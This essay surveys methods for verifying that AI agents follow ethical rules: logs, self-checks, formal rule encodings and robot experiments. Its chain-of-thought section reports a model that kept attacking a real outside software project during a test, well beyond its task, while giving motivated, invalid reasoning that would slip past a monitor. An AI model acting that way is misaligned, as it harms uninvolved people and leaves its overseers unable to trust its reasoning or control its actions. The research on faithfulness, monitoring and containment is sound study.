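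The recorder in the Asimov robot's governor is an ethical black box. Bremner and colleagues argue that sensor data and control records are not enough, because a reader must also be able to follow how the robot got from the data to its decision. They therefore wrote the program so that the agent adds a belief that it needs new tasks, and a rule with that belief as its condition calls the planner, a separate process that adds rescue tasks. The governor could have called the planner directly, but this way both steps appear in the log. They also want outsiders to be able to read such logs, and they complain that makers of partly autonomous vehicles have let only their own experts see the data.

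Like testing, a log covers only some of the possible runs, but it can expose false assumptions behind a proof. If the care robot's log shows that it selected "refuse" while the loudspeaker was reading out the list of drugs, the assumption that the robot faithfully executes the action it selects was false.

### Agents that check themselves

Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behavior in intelligent logical agents*, argues that certifying an agent before deployment is useful but insufficient if the agent later changes what it knows and believes. Costantini (2024) extends the argument to open systems, where agents of different kinds can join or leave at any time, so nobody can list the participants in advance. Costantini proposes a toolkit for building agents that monitor and check themselves as they run.

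In a logic program, a designer can do this with meta-rules, which govern when the agent may use its other rules. A meta-rule for the care robot might block any plan that discloses records to someone whose authority has lapsed. The robot's goals and past actions are also stored as data, so another meta-rule could make it drop the goal of answering a visitor who has already asked the same question under a different name. A check of the proposed action alone could not detect the repeated question.

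A self-check of this kind is a form of runtime enforcement, so it can guarantee obedience only under the six conditions of the theorem. Mediation and controlled updates need particular care because the check is part of the agent that it restrains. It also reads the same beliefs as the reasoning it is checking. If the robot wrongly believes that a visitor is authorised, the plan and the check will both approve. (An agent that tries to prove its own future reasoning sound faces a separate obstacle from mathematical logic.)

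### Reasoning that produces the action

Proofs, logs and self-checks all assume that the reasoning on display is the reasoning that produces the action. Imagine two care robots whose logs contain the same line: "Told x about the drugs, because x is authorised." The first runs a BDI program. The second uses a neural network to choose its replies, and a separate program then writes a plausible justification for each one. With s for the robot's situation, r for the recorded reasoning and a for the action, the two work like this:

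    BDI robot:         r = reason(s),    a = act(r)
    Explaining robot:  a = choose(s),    r = explain(s, a)

The semantics of the BDI robot's interpreter link its beliefs to its actions, because a plan runs only if its condition holds. If someone deletes the belief that x is authorised, the robot can no longer tell x anything. A proof that the robot holds this belief whenever the plan runs is therefore also a proof about what the robot does.

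Even if a verifier proves that the second robot's justification always includes the words "x is authorised", the robot could still read the records to everyone, authorised or not. Its justifications might usually be accurate, but nothing in its construction makes them so.

Even in a BDI program, the link between recorded reasoning and action depends on how the program is written. The library that Bremner and colleagues wrote lets a rule's condition contain arbitrary Python code. If a condition called an image classifier to decide whether a visitor looked trustworthy, the log would show that the condition held, but not why. The library also runs the first applicable rule on its list, so part of the reason for any action is that no earlier rule applied. A model checker accounts for this automatically, but a person reading a log that listed only the rule that ran would miss it. A Soar agent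 that has learned to skip its ethical deliberation no longer acts on it, even if the original rules are still readable.

### What language models write before they answer

Many large language models write out a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before giving an answer or taking an action. They fall between the two robots:

    Language model:    r = write(s),     a = continue(s, r)

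The reasoning text r comes before the action and can influence it. But the model still receives the whole situation s as input when it produces the action, so something in s can determine the action without appearing in r.

Training doesn't close this gap. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, rewarded correct answers and proper formatting without directly considering the content of the reasoning. This favours text that helps the model reach correct answers, even if the text isn't a valid derivation of them.

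*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a chain of thought faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on. One way to test this is to add hints to questions and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hints that change the model's answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did so with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question first without a hint, then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it or a claim that someone has seen the answer key. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model when the model switched to the suggested option.

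In 41,832 runs, hints influenced 10,276 answers. Models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought for 69.7% of these answers, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, but a false reminder of their own earlier answer in only 35.5%. The number of parameters a model used had little to do with how often it acknowledged hints.

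These rates depend heavily on how the responses are scored. Young's main figures come from a language model acting as judge. A second method, which combined keyword matching with a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their answers to users. Anyone monitoring such a model should therefore read the reasoning as well as the answer.

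Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 leading models 4,834 pairs of questions in which exactly one answer should be yes. One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the example the paper prints, the stated reason was that the comparison made no sense for places on different continents.

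Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the two questions differed in accuracy by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general leaning towards yes or no on similar questions. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The researchers suspect that the models lean towards an answer before constructing an argument for it. Signs of the bias were present inside the models before the reasoning began. But the researchers have not ruled out that different wording leads a model to recall different facts.

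The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but they measure whether pairs of answers are consistent, and answers can be consistent even when the chain of thought is unfaithful. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal states of nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks to estimate when each model settled on its answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two often differed. Most often, the model had already settled on its answer but kept writing as if it were still working the problem out.

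*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that reasoning text can influence a model's answer even when the model's output does not mention that influence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes the steps that a reader judges important from those that affect the output. An auditor may therefore understand every sentence of the reasoning without knowing which ones affected the answer.

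Looking inside the network does not yet solve this problem. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judged explanations by whether they help predict what would change a model's behaviour. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. They then asked another AI model to predict the effects of such edits, either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools that read the target model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions. In reasoning models, the researchers found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even when the chain of thought was visible.

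### The UK institute's replays

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI published its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) gives the technical details.

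The researchers replayed the episode from just before the attack, using a simulator in place of the internet so that nothing the model did could hurt anyone. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. They ran 25 replays per model at each of nine levels of added information.

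With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would do harm and was outside the task. But with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. An explicit prohibition therefore worked far better than facts that implied one, but it did not always work.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question, because the gap between answers and conduct was clear in only three models when the researchers just asked whether the maintainer was real. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes a parallel analysis by Anthropic in which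 Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

A BDI agent whose plan had the condition "x is not a real person" could not behave like this. It would use the same stored belief to answer a question about x and to check the plan's condition, so its answer and its action could differ only if the belief changed in between. A language model answers a question and continues a task in separate computations, and nothing in its architecture requires them to agree. Even if someone could prove that Mythos 5 always answers correctly when asked whether an attack is permitted, that would not prove that it never carries out a forbidden one.

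The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal their attacks. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered no and gave bad arguments. It inferred that its surroundings were artificial because the dates were in 2026, which was the current year. It also argued that the designers must have planted the target because a fair test must have a solution, but this follows only if the attack was the intended solution.

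Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favours conclusions that help a model finish its task, though they admit their evidence for this cause is indirect. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) also trace motivated reasoning in language models to reinforcement learning.

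### Useful evidence, but not a proof

Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring reply that a record can be useful without being complete. AISI's researchers write that they could not have understood the incident without the model's written reasoning, even though they had no clear way to verify it. Such reasoning may also be most faithful where monitoring matters most. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, and a complicated plan may be hard to carry out without writing parts of it down.

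This is a good argument for reading chains of thought, but it doesn't show that they can prove obedience. A faithfulness rate, like any test result, describes only the sampled runs. Even at the best rate in Young's experiment, 89.9%, about one influenced answer in ten went unexplained. Repeating the experiment would make the estimate more precise, but it would not establish what happens in every run.

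The failures may also be concentrated in harmful actions, where monitoring matters most. Motivated reasoning makes a harmful action look acceptable, so a monitor reading that reasoning can miss the harm. Random errors would be easier to catch, because a monitor that read enough of the reasoning would eventually detect something wrong. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident, because the model's invalid reasoning justified what it did.

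In a wider evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, while the three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or less. But the newer models also recognised much more often that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought wouldn't prove obedience. *Measuring AI Reasoning* notes that a chain of thought can accurately reflect what a model relied on and still be wrong. For example, it might faithfully record that a rule forbids an action, that finishing the task matters more, and that the model will therefore go ahead. A proof of obedience must show both that the reasoning controls the action and that the reasoning follows the rule.

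One way to restore the first of these is to have the language model write a program and let an ordinary interpreter run it. Young describes one such method, Faithful CoT, which gets the answer by executing the symbolic reasoning, so the answer always follows from that reasoning. The method works only for problems that someone can express symbolically, and the model may still translate the question wrongly.

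The other way is to check the model's actions separately instead of relying on its reasoning, as in the theorem, which assumes nothing about the planner. For testing, Järviniemi and colleagues similarly recommend environments in which a model cannot act outside the intended scope even if it tries. A barrier that blocks every connection to the outside world works equally well whether the model believes its target is real, believes it is simulated, or writes one thing and does another.

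## Do the formal rules say what the principle means?

An agent can follow its rules exactly and still do something terrible if the rules don't express what people meant. Dennis and Fisher encountered this problem in their own work, with a version of the smart-home agent JUNO that reasoned by the doctrine of double effect. When there was a fire after dark, the agent followed its encoding of the doctrine and left everyone inside.

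### The house that would not evacuate

The agent can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. A simplified version of its model has five mechanisms, each of which gives the exact condition for something to be true:

    lights_on          := turn_lights_on
    people_can_see     := lights_on or daylight
    people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
    danger_in_house    := fire
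    people_are_safe    := people_leave_house or not danger_in_house

Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of +10. The model lists no other utilities, so the rest can count as 0. It also lists the intended consequence of each action, which is that the lights are on for turning on the lights and that people leave the house for an evacuation attempt.

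After dark, people get out only if the agent does both. The agent permits an action only if it meets five conditions, one of which uses HERA's test for causes, under which x causes y if y would have been false without x. The table applies the conditions to doing both, before and after a repair that Dennis and Fisher suggest.

| Condition | Original model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| The action's own utility is not negative | passes (0) | passes (0) |
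| No intended consequence is negative | fails (lights on, −1) | passes |
| Some intended consequence is positive | fails (leaving 0, lights −1) | fails (leaving 0, lights 0) |
| Nothing negative causes anything positive | fails (the lights make people safe) | passes |
| All the consequences add up to more than 0 | passes (−1 + 10 = 9) | passes (9) |

Dennis and Fisher blame the condition about causes. The lights let people see, seeing lets them leave, and leaving makes them safe, so a consequence with negative utility is a means to a good one. The other options also fail. Doing nothing and attempting an evacuation in the dark each have a total utility of 0, and turning on the lights alone has a total of −1. JUNO therefore has no permitted action and does nothing.

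Two more conditions fail in the simplified model. The agent intends the lights to be on, which has negative utility. It also intends nothing with positive utility, because the +10 is assigned to people being safe and the model lists only leaving as intended. This second failure would also keep people inside at noon, when nobody needs the lights. The full program may have had further entries that avoided both failures.

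The printed formula for the condition about causes is also stricter than its description in words. It allows something negative to cause only other negative things, so it forbids the lights from enabling people to see, even though that has a utility of 0.

### Testing the repair

Dennis and Fisher first published the example in 2024, partly because the team behind JUNO could not agree on how to resolve it. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence that follows from the lights being on. The lights would then have a utility of 0 and the electricity −1. Using electricity doesn't help anyone leave, so nothing negative would be a means to anything good.

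As the table shows, this removes two of the three failures. The agent still intends nothing with positive utility, so it doesn't evacuate. If the designers also list people being safe as an intended consequence of the evacuation attempt, all five conditions hold and everyone gets out.

But the repair makes it easy to excuse real wrongs. In the case where someone pushes a man in front of a trolley to save two people, a designer could give "his body blocks the track" a utility of 0 and make his death a separate consequence of the collision. His death would then cause nothing good, so the rules would permit the push. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version of the doctrine would still reject it, because their test removes every formula that mentions the man, and without him the trolley doesn't stop. But a similar test applied to the house might remove every formula that mentions the lights, which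 would again leave people in the dark.

Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of closeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is hard to distinguish a harm that is a side effect of someone's means from one so close to the means that the person must intend it, and no proposed solution has clearly succeeded. A programmer who lists consequences must still decide, case by case, which harms are side effects and which are intended.

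The encyclopedia article also suggests a simpler explanation for what went wrong in the house. The doctrine concerns grave harms, such as a person's death. Surgeons can amputate limbs to save lives, and dentists can cause pain to find out which tooth hurts, without violating any plausible version of it. The encoding applied the same prohibition to every negative number, including the cost of a light bulb. Restricting the conditions about intentions and causes to grave harms would match the doctrine better than moving the −1 elsewhere, but someone would have to decide which harms are grave.

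### Why approval of the rules is not enough

Each line of the house's model looks like common sense, but together the lines forbid an evacuation. Dennis and Fisher missed this themselves, and they think many people would approve the model without noticing it. They offer the house as a counterexample to an advantage that designers claim for explicit rules. Designers argue that the people affected can read and approve the rules, and that an agent that applies the approved rules is therefore correct by construction and needs no further verification.

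They therefore want two kinds of proof. Proofs of correct implementation, such as the one about Asimov's laws, show that the mechanism applies its ethical theory faithfully. Proofs about scenarios, such as the one about a house fire, show that the agent does what people agree it should do in a given situation.

Engineers make a similar distinction between verification, which checks whether a system was built correctly, and validation, which checks whether it was the correct system to build. The house that reasoned by double effect would pass verification but fail validation.

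Proofs about scenarios depend on people knowing the right answer, and Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that many trolley problems have no agreed answer. The proofs also depend on someone thinking of the scenario. Approving an agent in advance is even harder if it learns its users' values after deployment. For such agents, Dennis and Fisher suggest storing the learned values as explicit rules, rechecking them against standard scenarios while the agent runs, and raising an alert if a user's preferences lead to something most people would reject.

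### What counts as manipulation?

The house's rules combined badly even though everyone knew what "lights on" meant. Words such as "harm" and "manipulates" bring a further problem, which *Formal Raising*, by Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump, illustrates with a small working program. The program holds a list of ethical properties, each with a priority. Protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, autonomy 70, non-manipulation 60, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. Let V(p, a) be the number of properties at priority p that action a violates. The program compares two actions from the highest priority down:

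    a is preferred to b if V(p, a) < V(p, b)
    at the highest priority p where the two numbers differ

In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is, and telling the truth would endanger that person's life, but lying violates truthfulness. The two actions differ at priority 100, so the program ranks the lie higher. Nobody had to write an exception for lies that save lives, and the output can still record the violation of truthfulness. The house would have evacuated under this scheme, because staying inside violates protection of life.

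If two actions violate the same number of properties at every level, the program reports that its ethical model ranks neither above the other. Another part of the system may then ask a person, add a property, or choose on non-ethical grounds. Drechsler and Plump argue that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give a false impression of ethical certainty.

The program also allows hard rules. Before comparing priorities, it rejects any action that breaks a hard rule if an alternative breaks none. In the printed code, non-discrimination is a hard rule but protection of life is not, so the program would let someone die rather than save them by a discriminatory criterion. The hard rule seems reasonable in the paper's example, which compares discrimination with a minor inconvenience. But a hospital manager who saw protection of life at the top of the list with priority 100 could easily approve the list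 without realising that a rule further down overrides the first one.

In the manipulation example, an assistant advising a user can either apply misleading emotional pressure or present the facts, make a recommendation and leave the decision to the user. The program ranks the honest option higher because the other violates autonomy and non-manipulation. But the program only compares yes-or-no values for each property. Some other component has to read the conversation and set those values, including the one for whether the pressure is manipulative.

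Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that this makes the guarantee conditional. If the other component classifies the pressure as ordinary persuasion, the program can reason correctly and still reach the wrong decision. In this example, the two actions would then tie, and the system might choose the one more likely to change the user's mind.

They compare this to hardware verification, where a proof also applies only to a model of the circuit. The comparison makes the ethical case look easier than it is. Engineers can measure whether a wire carries the voltage the model assigns to it. But people who agree on every fact about a conversation can still disagree about whether it was manipulative, so there may be nothing to measure the classifier against.

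### Searching for conflicts and gaps

Some faults in a set of rules are detectable without settling what the words mean. Researchers at York, Toronto and elsewhere have built tools for this around SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Lawyers, ethicists and other non-programmers can write the rules in a language close to English. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give two for a home-care robot, which amount to the following:

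- R2: If the smoke alarm sounds, call for emergency help in the next two minutes.
- R3: If someone is on the floor, call for help in the next four minutes. But if the person doesn't agree to a call, make none for four minutes.

Both look sensible, and the second respects the wishes of someone who has fallen but doesn't want help. Suppose she refuses help and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. R2 requires a call by the third minute and R3 forbids one until the fourth, so the robot must break one of them.

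Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, so that the robot can wait it out and still call in time. This removes the contradiction, but it also lets the robot override any refusal after a minute, even when there is no fire. Another solution would be to let a smoke alarm cancel the ban. Their description of the finished robot gives the alarm this precedence, although neither rule mentions it. People still have to choose between these remedies after a tool has shown that the rules conflict.

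R3 has a worse fault that involves no conflict. It forbids the robot to call for help when someone is lying unconscious on the floor, because an unconscious person can't assent. Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by applying the ban only if the person is responsive. The robot then needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

Two toolkits search for such faults. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into a process algebra, a notation for interacting processes, and compares them in pairs. It can also check a model of the robot against the rules. In one example, it found a run in which the robot kept fetching ingredients after a fall and called for help a minute late.

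The other toolkit checks all the rules together, which matters because three rules can conflict even when every pair is compatible. Suppose a care robot has three rules. If a patient refuses her medicine, it must ring her daughter within five hours. Whenever it rings the daughter, it must send her the day's log within five hours. After a refusal, it must not share any log for ten hours. The robot can obey any two of these rules after a refusal, but not all three.

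*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes this second toolkit, and Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, explain how it works. It translates the rules into logical formulas and asks a solver whether they can all be true together with some added statement:

- To find out whether a rule can ever apply without a conflict, add that something triggers it. If there is no solution, triggering the rule always leads to a conflict.
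- To find out whether a rule is redundant, remove it and add that the agent violates it. If there is no solution, the other rules already imply it.
- To find gaps, add some behaviour that people want to prevent. A solution is a run in which the agent obeys every rule and does the unwanted thing anyway.
- To find out whether the rules are too strict, add something the agent is supposed to achieve. If there is no solution, the rules prevent it.

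Conflicts that arise only in particular situations, such as the fall followed by a fire, are harder to find. The toolkit has to look for situations from which every possible continuation breaks a rule, and its method detects only some of them.

Teams of ethicists, lawyers, philosophers, psychologists, safety analysts and engineers tried it in nine case studies, on systems including care robots, factory robots and drones that look for tree disease. It found 62 issues in 233 rules. Experts had written these rules carefully, so finding roughly one issue for every four rules is good evidence that reading a rule set is a poor way to check it. But the search for gaps covers only behaviours that someone has listed as unwanted, so the count of 62 leaves out any gaps that nobody thought to look for.

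The solver also treats each term as a bare symbol. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, give the example of two rules for a robot with a low battery, one to mute notifications and the other to send the user a warning. A person would see the conflict at once, but the solver can't detect it because nothing in the logic connects MuteNotifications to SendUserWarning. The researchers used GPT-4 to suggest relations between terms, and it identified this contradiction. A filter removes suggestions that are inconsistent with each other, and the stakeholders review the rest. The language model can fill in common sense that people forgot to write down, but any result then depends on the relations it proposed and the people who accepted them.

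### How undressed is undressed?

Another way to handle vague words is to give them degrees, as in Dyoub and Lisi's care robot. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, apply this idea to a SLEEC rule about curtains. The robot should open them when the user asks, unless she is undressed, in which case it should refuse unless she is highly distressed. They rewrite the rule as an if-then-else chain because "unless" is ambiguous when used twice.

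The user scores each kind of clothing by how dressed it makes her. In the paper's example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a dress 1, and socks or a hat about 0.1. She counts as dressed if the total reaches 0.8, so a T-shirt and trousers are enough, but a sock and a hat are not. For distress, the robot combines her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature into a number between 0 and 1 and counts anything above 0.6 as high. In the example she scores 0.635, so the robot opens the curtains even though she is undressed.

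Different users can set different thresholds on the scores, which is useful for a concept that varies with culture and taste. But the robot must either open the curtains or leave them closed, and a score of 0.61 leads to the opposite action from 0.60. Assadi and Inverardi set the distress threshold at the point where the "high" category starts to dominate in their calculation. They report no trial with users, so there is no evidence that 0.6 matches what anyone means by "highly distressed". A verifier could prove that the robot applies the threshold perfectly even if the threshold doesn't match what users mean.

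### Whose principles?

Even a perfect translation has to start from somebody's principles. Drechsler and Plump point out that two institutions can run the same program with different priorities and get different decisions. Suppose a care robot can prevent serious harm only by disclosing confidential information. If preventing serious harm has a priority of 90 and privacy has a priority of 40, the robot discloses the information. If another hospital reversed the two numbers, its robot would keep the information confidential. Both robots could have a valid proof that they obey their principles.

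Calinescu and colleagues note that people may interpret the same value differently and never agree on the requirements. They also see no established way to tell when a set of rules is complete enough. They would rather cancel a project than deploy an agent whose stakeholders can't agree, and they count cancellation as a good outcome. That policy is reasonable for a care robot with a few dozen stakeholders, but it would probably rule out deploying an agent with millions of users.

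Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, regard this disagreement as the main weakness of attempts to align AI with human values, because it leaves those attempts without a well-defined target. They want to replace those values with a principle that every rational agent must accept, whatever else it values. The philosopher Alan Gewirth claimed in 1978 to have proved such a principle, and other researchers have since checked a version of the proof by computer.

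### Gewirth's argument in a proof assistant

Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency tells agents to act in accord with other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. Gewirth held that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts themselves by denying it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, reconstructed the argument in Isabelle/HOL. They used the deontic logic of Carmo and Jones, which can handle broken duties, together with a logic for words such as "I" whose reference depends on the speaker. The reconstruction runs as follows:

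1. I act for some purpose.
2. That purpose is therefore good, by my lights.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore a necessary good for me.
5. They therefore ought to obtain.
6. It therefore ought to be possible for them to obtain.
7. It therefore ought to be that nobody interferes with them.
8. This is what it means for me to have a right to them.
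9. "I" could be any agent, so every agent has this right.

Isabelle verifies the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. A model finder also showed that the premises are consistent, by finding a situation with one individual and two possible worlds in which they are all true.

The proof needs three premises that Gewirth had not stated in this form. Step 5 needs the premise that something possible ought to obtain if an agent necessarily regards it as good. Step 6 needs "ought implies ought to can", which modifies Kant's principle that ought implies can. Step 7 needs the premise that someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is not actually possible. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the issues they repaired minor, which is correct from a logician's point of view.

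The argument's most important philosophical assumption is the premise behind step 5. A familiar objection to Gewirth is that "I need this" doesn't imply "others ought to let me have it". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the premise as an instrumental obligation, the kind a person has when pursuing their own ends. But the "ought" in their formula isn't relative to anyone, and the premise applies to every agent's goods from every agent's point of view. An egoist would accept that her own necessary goods give her reasons to act but deny that other people's goods do. For her, the premise already assumes most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

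The premise about interference is hard to accept as written. It implies that if an incurable disease makes someone's well-being impossible, somebody is interfering with it. Step 2 is also open to doubt, because people sometimes act on purposes they don't consider good, as many smokers do. Neither objection affects the proof's validity. Isabelle verifies that the conclusion follows from the premises, and a critic can now point to the exact line they reject.

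Other attempts to derive ethics from consistency have a similar problem. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) proposes that an agent's reasons for an action must be consistent with everyone acting on them. Its example is a thief who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole watches, shops would improve their security and he wouldn't get away with it, so the theft fails the test. But the result depends on how he states his reasons. If he adds that the shop's only camera broke this morning, few people share his reasons, and the theft may pass.

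### A valid derivation and an obedient agent

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori develop Kornai's earlier proposal to use Gewirth's principle to make advanced AI safe. They expect that an agent's alignment with human values may fade as it evolves, while its rationality can only increase, because more rational agents will outcompete the rest. An ethics that followed from rationality would therefore become more secure as the agent improved. They hope for systems that find the principle too compelling to depart from.

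Fuenmayor and Benzmüller don't commit to this claim. They say the merits of their work don't depend on it, and they plan to test it by putting their encoding into virtual agents.

The logic they use gives a strong reason for doubt. In it, something is obligatory only if it could fail to happen. A right is an obligation that nobody interfere. So the theorem that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being implies that somebody could violate that right. An agent that accepts the principle and then breaks it has done wrong, but its beliefs remain consistent. According to Gewirth, the contradiction comes from denying the right, and an agent can violate a right without denying it.

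Kornai and colleagues raise much the same difficulty among their open problems. One is what they call the cheesecake problem, after the thought "I know I shouldn't, but". Another comes from David Hume, who held that reason is the slave of the passions. In a system that combines a theorem prover with components that maximise some reward, one has to control the other. A proof about what the agent ought to do affects what it does only if the prover has control. Kornai and colleagues leave this question to experiments and describe much of their proposal as a research plan.

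For those experiments, they would confine the system to a sandbox where it can run only theorem provers and output only verified proofs. This sandbox enforces mediation, in the sense used in the earlier theorem, and would work equally well for a system without Gewirth's principle.

An agent determined to follow the principle would still have to interpret it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller treat freedom and well-being as a single property, which is enough for the proof. When a patient refuses the medicine she needs, a care robot has to choose between her freedom and her well-being, and the theorem gives it no way to decide.

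## Does a proof about decisions hold in the world?

Even if a robot's rules match exactly what people meant by a principle, and a proof shows that the robot always picks the best action by those rules, people can still get hurt if the robot is wrong about what its actions will do. Researchers have run one small experiment of this kind with physical robots and also verified it with a model checker, so the proofs can be compared with what happened.

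### A robot that simulates its actions

In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a robot a consequence engine, a program that simulates each action the robot could take next and scores the result for everyone nearby. The simulator in the later Asimov governor does the same job. In their example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. Scores run from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, and a low-speed collision counts as 4.

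| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least bad for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into her before she reaches the hole.

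The physical trials used e-pucks, which are small, simple mobile robots, both as the rescuer and as stand-ins for people. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The engine began a new round of simulation every half second. In that time it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement, enough to cover 10 seconds of each of 30 possible actions. The rescuer's own sensors only had to detect nearby obstacles, because the experimenters told it where the hole was and a tracking system supplied every robot's position.

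When there was only one "human", the robot saved it in every run. As the robot came close, the "human's" own obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole. The experimenters then added a second "human" at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

In Winfield's own account, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), there was clearly time to save one "human" even in the runs where the robot saved neither. The robot failed because it set off towards one, switched to the other and lost too much time. Its successes were partly luck, because the "humans" never started at exactly the same moment or place, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between them, but they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering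 grounds.

In those 14 runs, the engine could have picked the highest-scoring action every half second and still let both "humans" reach the hole. A proof that each decision is the best available would not have ruled out this failure, because the problem was the sequence of decisions.

### The same robot on a five-by-five grid

Dennis and colleagues verified the design in 2015 with the model checker AJPF. They first had to rewrite the engine in a form that AJPF could check. The new version has two operational rules, which define what each step of the program does to its data. The rule called Model Applicable Actions runs a simulation of every available action and records the outcome for each actor. The rule called Evaluating Outcomes then filters the actions, first by what happens to humans and then by what happens to the robot:

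    cost(h, a) = total severity of the outcomes predicted for actors of type h if the robot does a
    keep(h, A) = the actions in A with the lowest cost(h, a)
    selected   = keep(robot, keep(human, A))

Severities add up, so two humans in the hole are worse than one. The robot takes the selected action that brings it closest to its goal. The physical robot's program instead added up weighted scores for approaching the goal and for helping anyone in danger, and relied on the weights to put people first.

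A model checker cannot search the infinitely many positions in a physical arena, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot and two humans start along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because in some runs one of them does. The hole ends up between her and the robot, which cannot get to her in a straight line without falling in first. The researchers therefore proved a weaker property. For the first human, h1, it is

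    □((B danger(h1) ∧ B path_to(h1)) → □¬B in_hole(h1))

In words, whenever the robot believes that h1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it will never believe that she has fallen in. The same formula holds for the second human, h2.

Dennis and colleagues point out that one would not expect both formulas to hold, since both humans can be in danger at once and the robot would have to leave one of them. The formulas hold because the robot's first move happens always to take it to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, before it can tell that anyone is in danger. Whenever both humans then head for the hole, the hole lies between the robot and h2. The robot never believes it has a safe path to her, so the condition in the formula about h2 is false, and the formula remains true even though she falls in.

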